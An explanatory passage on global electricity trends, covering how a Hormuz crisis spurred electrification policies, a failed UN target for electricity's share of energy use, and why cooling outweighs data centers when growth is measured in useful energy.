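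The crisis could raise electricity demand over time, even though expensive gas lowered it in some countries in 2026. Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026) reports that 25 countries have announced policies to promote electrification since February. An importer that replaces gasoline cars with electric ones uses less oil and more electricity, which it can generate from its own sun, wind or coal. Imports of solar panels and batteries into Africa and Asia also rose quickly in 2026. Panels that households and factories install may be missing from grid records, so measured demand could understate the change.

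At the UN climate talks in Antalya in November, governments failed to adopt a goal of raising electricity to 35% of final energy use by 2035. In February, the IEA expected the share to rise from 21% in 2025 to 24% in 2030, or 0.6 percentage points a year. Reaching 35% in 2035 would take 1.4 percentage points a year from 2025, more than twice that pace.

Evans reports that cooling accounts for 40% of the growth in useful energy over the next decade in the new *Outlook*. Useful energy is the heat, cold, light or motion that people get from their equipment, after losses. The 40% is not a share of electricity growth, because an air conditioner typically removes three or more units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses. Computers have no comparable multiplier, so cooling looks larger relative to data centers when measured in useful energy than in electricity. In one of the scenarios, data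 centers would use roughly 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, close to 3% of the 33,600 TWh that the IEA forecast in February for the whole world that year.
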